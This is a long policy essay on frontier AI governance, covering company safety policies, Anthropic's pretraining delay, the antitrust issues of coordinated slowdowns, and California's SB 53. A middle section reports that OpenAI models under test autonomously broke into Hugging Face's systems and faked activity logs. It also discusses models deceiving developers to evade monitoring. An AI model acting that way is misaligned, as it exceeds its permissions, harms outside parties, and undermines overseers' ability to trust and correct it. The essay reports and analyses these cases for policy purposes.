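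The argument for such a clause is that safeguards lose much of their value when people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can use a rival's model to learn how to attack a power station, refusing to answer mostly sends the attacker to the rival. The careful company loses customers, and perhaps influence over how the industry develops, without making the power station much safer.

But if several companies have such clauses, the least careful one can lower standards for all of them. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10 and three companies start at 9. If one drops to 5, the other two can drop to 6 and still be more protective than the first. If it then drops to 2, they can drop to 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges its own contribution to that risk and can conclude that lowering its safeguards makes little difference when the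 others have already lowered theirs.

Anthropic also has clauses about rivals, and some of them make its commitments stricter. If Anthropic finds that a competitor has a much better safeguard that it could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match it. It also promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker.

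Neither situation seems likely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. Strong evidence about every competitor would have to cover companies in China. Most probably, several companies will be close together and some will be careless. Anthropic has promised that in that case it will report the risk, justify going ahead and argue publicly for better rules, though it may still choose to stop.

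### Whether a company can bind itself

Anthropic defends revising its policy partly by citing its own mistakes. The 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the company later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. Testing every three months led teams to rush. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A rule that nobody could revise would have preserved all these mistakes. Collingridge recommended reversible decisions to avoid this danger.

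Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite differently, arguing that if one company pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen this objection in 2023, when it promised to pause. Between the two versions, the company learned less about AI than about how much it would have to give up to keep the promise.

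The argument against revisable promises is that they fail when people need them. A company has no reason to break a promise to pause until pausing becomes expensive, and at that point it can rewrite the promise instead. A regulator or employee who relied on the old text then has no remedy. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research lasted partly because scientists could not rewrite it themselves.

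A safety commitment still has some force even if the company can revise it. Anthropic has to publish each change to its policy by the day it takes effect, and its board has to approve the change in consultation with the trust. The policy also gives employees a standard to cite to their managers. Governments have begun to add legal force through the EU's code and a California law that requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how its practices fit those rules. Such laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, though it can still weaken the text.

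Someone also has to notice when a company breaks its commitments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the filters were off for 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded its own earlier verdict as a result. The duty to publish risk reports exposed the lapse, but only long after it began, and the public had to rely on the company to report itself.

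It is probably best to let companies revise the details of their commitments but give someone else control over the parts that restrict them most. An outside body could approve any change that weakens a safeguard, or such changes could take effect only after six months. Companies could then improve their tests quickly but could not loosen a threshold just before a model crossed it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

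On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

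Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

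The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put both measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low.

This is largely because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods while the training run waits, and can use what they find when it starts. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and limits the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work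 by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require at first, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and the model that produced them relies on many assumptions about how AI research speeds up.

Rivals further limit what one company can achieve. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous model in 12 months and a competitor in 13. If Anthropic alone delays by six weeks, the competitor builds the first such model and the world gains only one month. If Anthropic was already behind, its delay gains no time. If both delay, the world gains the full six weeks. Anthropic made this point earlier in the year, in a passage that Downes (2026) quotes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without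 creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

The delay could still be worthwhile. Anthropic cannot retrieve model weights once they are stolen, so it makes sense to improve security before creating them. Amodei also believes good practices spread. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects some candidates may name a practice just to show they would fit in.

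Other critics think Anthropic is offering far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by an international agreement, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years.

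One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but neither reader could check. The 14-day wait is also easy to abandon, because it is not mentioned in the July text that Anthropic (2026) still listed as its current policy on 2 December.

### Slowing down together and competition law

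If restraint works only when rivals share it, they need a way to agree on it. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously.

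Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers claim the leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Customers do usually lose when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, because they pay the same price for a worse product than they would otherwise have had.

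US law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. If they can show it, good intentions may not help the companies much. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thought it dangerous should ask Congress for an exception.

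Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman answered that safety work doesn't have to wait for a waiver. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different kinds of work. A company can improve its own security, publish its methods and delay its own model without anyone's permission. It takes a much larger legal risk if it agrees with its competitors on when to train their next models.

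Opponents of a waiver worry that it could protect a cartel. The companies best placed to agree on a safe pace would also gain most from slower competition, and they might choose rules that smaller rivals could not meet. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

With guidance, companies would know which conversations the government considers lawful, but private customers could still sue, as the subscribers did in September. Congress could protect companies from those suits as well by passing an exemption. It could limit the exemption to safety standards and the timing of the most advanced training runs, exclude prices and customers, require officials to attend the meetings, and end the exemption after two years. Congress could also avoid the problem by imposing a waiting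 period itself, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

### Employees and outside evaluators

Outsiders can learn whether a company keeps its promises mainly from its employees and from evaluators it lets in. Many employees want their companies to be able to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that staff at several laboratories, including senior people at OpenAI, signed an open letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI development, and that Anthropic endorsed it.

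OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

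The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details that could help someone steal or misuse a model. But evaluators need some of the same information to judge whether a model is safe, and the company decides what can be shared. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, researchers elsewhere may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

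Written rules agreed in advance would reduce the uncertainty. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and rules out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The policy does not give staff a general right to pass confidential information to an evaluator. Anthropic also wrote these protections itself and can change them. Legal protection for employees who speak to an approved evaluator would be harder for a company to withdraw.

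Outside evaluators have more independence but still depend on the company for access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published review. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. METR still publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. An evaluator that relied on one company for most of its income might have been less willing to disagree publicly.

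Anthropic has since gone further and started working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist David Karpf objects to the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) because bank supervisors are backed by government penalties. An evaluator who finds a serious problem at Anthropic can report it and try to persuade the company, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

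## California's frontier AI law and the incidents of 2026

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect the following January, lets California's attorney general sue to fine an AI company that breaks its own safety framework, a power outside evaluators lack. The bill was meant to prepare for disasters that no AI model had yet caused. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to tell them.

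### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 the California Legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, a computing threshold ten times the EU's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers, before training such a model, to put cybersecurity safeguards in place, make sure they could shut the model down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

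An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set standards for the audits and could have changed which models the law covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would also have penalised developers whose models killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), liability for harm and the shutdown duty would have applied only to models that developers directly controlled. A company that had published an open-weight model would therefore not have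 had to switch off copies on other people's computers.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they thought it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

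Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic tasks. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

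Addressing these objections would require different laws. A legislature would have to cover more developers than SB 1047 did if it wanted to reach small, dangerous models. To avoid burdening basic tasks, it would regulate uses, as the EU had first tried to do. Newsom also had an industry to protect, and he began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

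### How "trust but verify" was meant to work

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to study frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulation, the kinds of evidence Newsom had asked for.

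The group's approach became known as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting it into practice, Scott Singer and colleagues present it as a response to the evidence dilemma. The government trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge. It then checks what they say about their risks and whether the practices work, and uses what it learns to write better rules.

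Suppose a company decides to test each new model for skill at breaking into computer systems. It chooses the test and publishes its choice. The law then requires the company to run the test, publish a summary of the results and report serious accidents, and protects an employee who reveals that the company skipped the test. The state needs to know much less about AI at the start than it would have under SB 1047, but it depends heavily on the information it receives.

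The working group, whose advice the Assembly committee quotes at length, wanted independent evaluation of companies' safety measures. It recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them too. It also warned that a capable model might deceive its developer to evade oversight, and said governments should therefore pay attention to how companies use models internally before release.

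The group advised lawmakers to make sure they could replace a threshold's metric as well as change its number. It warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model.

### The two texts compared

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, and operators of computing clusters | Developers of models that took over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
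| What triggers the duties | Preparing to train or release a covered model | Training or releasing a covered model, or a "critical safety incident" |
| Main duties | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, assess its dangers, and not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and report incidents within 15 days |
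| Outside checks | Independent audits | None required, but a large developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat to public safety | The attorney general can sue over missing documents or reports, false statements, or a broken framework |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
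| Who can change the scope | A state board | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The $1 million limit is low for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that can face the penalty. The EU can fine such a company 3% of its annual revenue, or 15 times as much, and the gap widens as revenue grows.

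### Which objections the concessions answered

SB 53's largest concession was to drop SB 1047's safety requirements and ask companies to describe their own. Anthropic had complained of "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill and supported SB 53, which left them out. It told the committee that the new bill would formalise leading companies' existing practices and keep competition from weakening them.

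But SB 53 set no minimum for those practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that a company could publish a framework saying it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it thought the risk unimportant. A company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new framework. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

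Other concessions came in amendments of 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen and says legislators made them to address opponents' concerns. Many answer particular complaints from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association:

- Companies worried about trade secrets and security, so legislators took assessments of internal models out of the public reports. Large developers now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
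- The associations considered the penalties excessive. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The associations still objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error.
- They also opposed special whistleblower rules for one industry. Legislators kept the rules but removed contractors, so an outside tester whom a company hires has no protection under them.
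- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared from the bill, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation.

The whistleblower protection is narrow even for employees. It covers safety staff who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to an outside evaluator such as METR.

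Earlier drafts of the bill required companies to report some kinds of incident whether or not they caused harm. The September text limited several of these to incidents that did cause harm. This was one of the least noticed amendments, but it mattered most in 2026. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

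SB 53 did not address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It kept the earlier bill's computing threshold and added a test of company size, which the working group had advised against. The trade associations pointed this out and named DeepSeek as the kind of developer the bill would largely miss. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that SB 1047's duties and penalties had troubled him more than its threshold did. He also had the working group's evidence by then, and the bill had much wider support than SB 1047. Trade unions, the University of California and dozens of campaign groups backed it, and an earlier version of SB 53 had passed the state senate 37 to 0.

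### Applying the definitions to the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained access to Hugging Face's systems, though no one had told them to. KQED described it as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company autonomously. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models even if their developers have not released them. So OpenAI could not avoid the law by arguing that one of the models was still unreleased, as a developer might under the EU's AI Act. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on two definitions.

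A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also be of certain kinds, which include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach in July fits both of these descriptions, but it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

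The breach could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because a risk can exist before the harm does. A model that can break into a software company might also be able to break into a hospital. But the developer's duty to report begins with a **critical safety incident**, not with the discovery of such a risk. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the July incident qualify? |
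|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the harm was far below the required size |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody died or suffered injury |
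| A model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

That leaves only the last kind, which has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, but could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete their task. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This finding makes deception considerably easier to show.

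The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skill, but as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it had not designed the test to produce deception or an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in AI capability increase the potential for catastrophe somewhat, and that a breach with little damage falls far short of mass injury. But the breach showed that models could defeat their developer's restrictions and attack an outsider, which is much of what a catastrophic cyberattack would require. SB 53 does not define a "material" increase, so reasonable officials could disagree about whether the breach meets this condition.

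### What the state concluded

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether the law required companies to report this incident or any other from the past year.

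Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published the evidence about the logs, so the state's conclusion may have rested on weaker evidence of deception. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, and a court could settle the question if he sued OpenAI. He could also examine whether OpenAI followed its own framework, since breaking it is a violation even if the company had no duty to report the incident.

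A mandatory report might have given the state very little information anyway, and OpenAI's voluntary disclosure revealed more. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report would have been exempt from public records requests, and the public would have seen it only as part of an anonymised yearly summary, the first due in 2027.

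Voluntary disclosure is also limited because the company sets the terms. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. If SB 53 had covered serious losses of control that injured nobody, the state might have heard about the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, depending on what OpenAI understood in May.

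### The same trigger in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does. OpenAI's duty to report the breach would therefore have been just as doubtful under either law.

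The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in 2025 was stronger than California's in some ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, required their safety protocols to be reasonable, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Copying the definition lets companies use one procedure in three states, but it also reproduced the gap before any state had seen how the definition worked in practice. If one state had chosen a lower trigger, its officials might have received a report to compare with OpenAI's account. Arnold and Llerena also complain that some of the state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal models, even though the federal government would probably take the lead on a serious threat to national security.

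### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no other major AI developer had yet asked for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

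The word "could" in that proposal means that a model's behaviour would count before it had injured anyone or destroyed anything, so the proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It is still fairly narrow compared with Arnold and Llerena's, which would require reports of any incident likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures.

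*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who suspected that stricter rules would protect OpenAI's lead because large companies could absorb the expense more easily than their competitors. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required meaningful amounts of computing power. A law that imposed them on everyone would burden its rivals too. OpenAI's request for regulation also improved its public image a month after an embarrassing breach.

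How justified the suspicion is depends on who would have to comply. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and rivals such as Google can afford a monitoring team. But every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, regardless of revenue. If legislators attached OpenAI's monitoring requirement to that reporting duty, the burden would be greatest for a small company training its first frontier model. Legislators could reduce this burden without giving up the protection by providing shared monitoring tools or phasing in the requirement.

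### The November report and the December bills

By the autumn, Newsom wanted to go further than OpenAI had asked. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises his administration's report of 18 November, which recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy models. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The report also proposes letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI without human input.

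Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047. The state now has more of the institutions needed to carry them out, because Newsom recently signed two laws on independent checks. One provides for organisations that can verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Without such preparation, companies required to use outside testers could have to choose among testers of unknown quality.

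On 7 December, legislators introduced 21 AI bills, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story. The most direct response to the July incident is Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency.

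AB 1's lower threshold of one serious injury, instead of 50, would not by itself have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the breach injured nobody. The lower threshold would matter indirectly, because a company must report deception that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. It is much easier to argue that a model's behaviour makes one serious injury more likely than that it makes 50 more likely. AB 1 would also expressly require companies to disclose incidents like those of 2026, which would do more to close the gap than the lower threshold.

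According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and place evaluators inside companies. The lower threshold partly addresses Newsom's 2024 concern about smaller models but, as in the EU, it could also cover developers well behind the frontier.

The other bills go further in several directions:

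- SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance.
- SB 11 would impose a moratorium.
- Other proposals include a moratorium on data centres and a bill that would classify certain AI agents as weapons of mass destruction.

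Bonta and the state's justice department are sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz also endorses both, though he says he would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to take that risk. His change of mind shows how quickly an incident can widen the range of acceptable policies, but the risk of bad implementation remains. A speed limit on AI would require officials to measure progress, which researchers find difficult. The Legislature can begin considering the bills in January.

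### Whether the law came too early or the trigger was too high

A critic of early legislation could say that California spent two years debating a danger and still wrote a rule that did not cover it. SB 53 closely resembles the report-first policy in the worked comparison, which did best only because officials learned from the reports. If no reports come, the government pays 1 for the reporting law and 1.2 for a later rule that prevents only 2 units of harm, for a net result of -0.2, compared with +0.8 for waiting.

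California's legislators foresaw the right danger in 2025, since SB 53's opening findings mention hacking by AI and loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks. But they made the reporting duty depend largely on injury, so much of a law meant to be anticipatory became reactive. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a government does not need a company's report to learn that 50 people have died. A report is most useful when something has gone wrong but nobody has been hurt yet.

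The deception category was meant to cover some of these cases, but a company must first investigate whether its model deceived it, and whether this increased the risk of catastrophe, to know whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice, with details to follow. That would address the trade associations' complaint that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days.

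A trigger can also be too low. If companies had to report every time a model ignored an instruction during a test, officials might receive thousands of reports and overlook the few that mattered. But California could make its present trigger much lower without causing this problem. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, few enough for a small office to review. A rule could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system. Such access is easier to establish than deception, and the requirement would apply whether or not anyone was injured.

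SB 53 requires annual review of the wrong part of the law. Each year the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has no duty to review the definitions of a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. Legislators anticipated that models might outgrow the computing threshold, but they assigned no agency to review what triggers a report. The September amendments also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, so acting on the department's recommendations requires a new statute.

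The existing law still helped afterwards because it gave legislators a text to amend, an office to receive reports and a public dispute about a specific definition. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, and want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen independent evaluation. Some of these writers have ties to the companies and agencies involved. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and another of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Andrew Doris, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 and supports AB 1, said more bluntly that the law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

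### The veto in hindsight

Newsom still says that vetoing SB 1047 was "the right decision at the time". When Mission Local asked about the veto, his spokesperson said he had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The thresholds for developers and models fit that description, but the reporting trigger that failed in July does not.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. This is plausible, because the bill allowed penalties for theft or property damage without requiring a minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. It is harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the incident. Auditors might have found OpenAI's security weak, or they might have approved it, since nobody had seen models behave this way outside their developer's systems. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have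 sped up state policy by about two years.

In September, Wiener, then running for Congress, said of the bill's supporters that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". By December he was more diplomatic about Newsom's change of position, calling it "a 'Welcome to the team' situation". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, also considers the veto a mistake. He compares AI safety to national security, where governments plan their response before an attack.

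Newsom's defence is stronger for 2024 than for 2025. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, there was little evidence, and he had a reason to ask experts for more. By September 2025, the experts had recommended independent evaluation and warned about models that deceive their developers before release. That month, legislators removed the audits and narrowed the incidents that companies had to report, and Newsom signed the result. Waiting for better evidence was no longer the reason for these decisions, which left the state without a report in July 2026.

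Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna thinks AI is better regulated by the federal government and has called for a national institute with authority over the training method he blames for the incident. Congress has not created such an institute, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

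## The contest between US states and Congress over who writes the rules

California's legislators can take up AB 1 in January because Congress has never passed a law that stops them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call both preemption.

A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states can require higher pay but can't let most employers pay less. If Congress turned it into a ceiling, states could no longer require higher pay. The argument over AI is mostly about whether federal law should set a ceiling on how strict state rules can be.

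When Congress preempts state rules on a familiar danger, it can compare the rules it is abolishing with its own. It can't do this for a capability that nobody has seen, so it has to decide who may respond before anyone knows what the response should be. A ban of three years would be long by the standards of AI. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of

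2^(36 ÷ 3.6) = 2^10 ≈ 1,000.

If the trend held and a new danger appeared during the ban, only the federal government could write new rules for it, and Congress might take longer than three years to agree on any.

### The failed moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, then by cutting it to five years with exceptions for child safety, but the second compromise collapsed within days.

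On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). The margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

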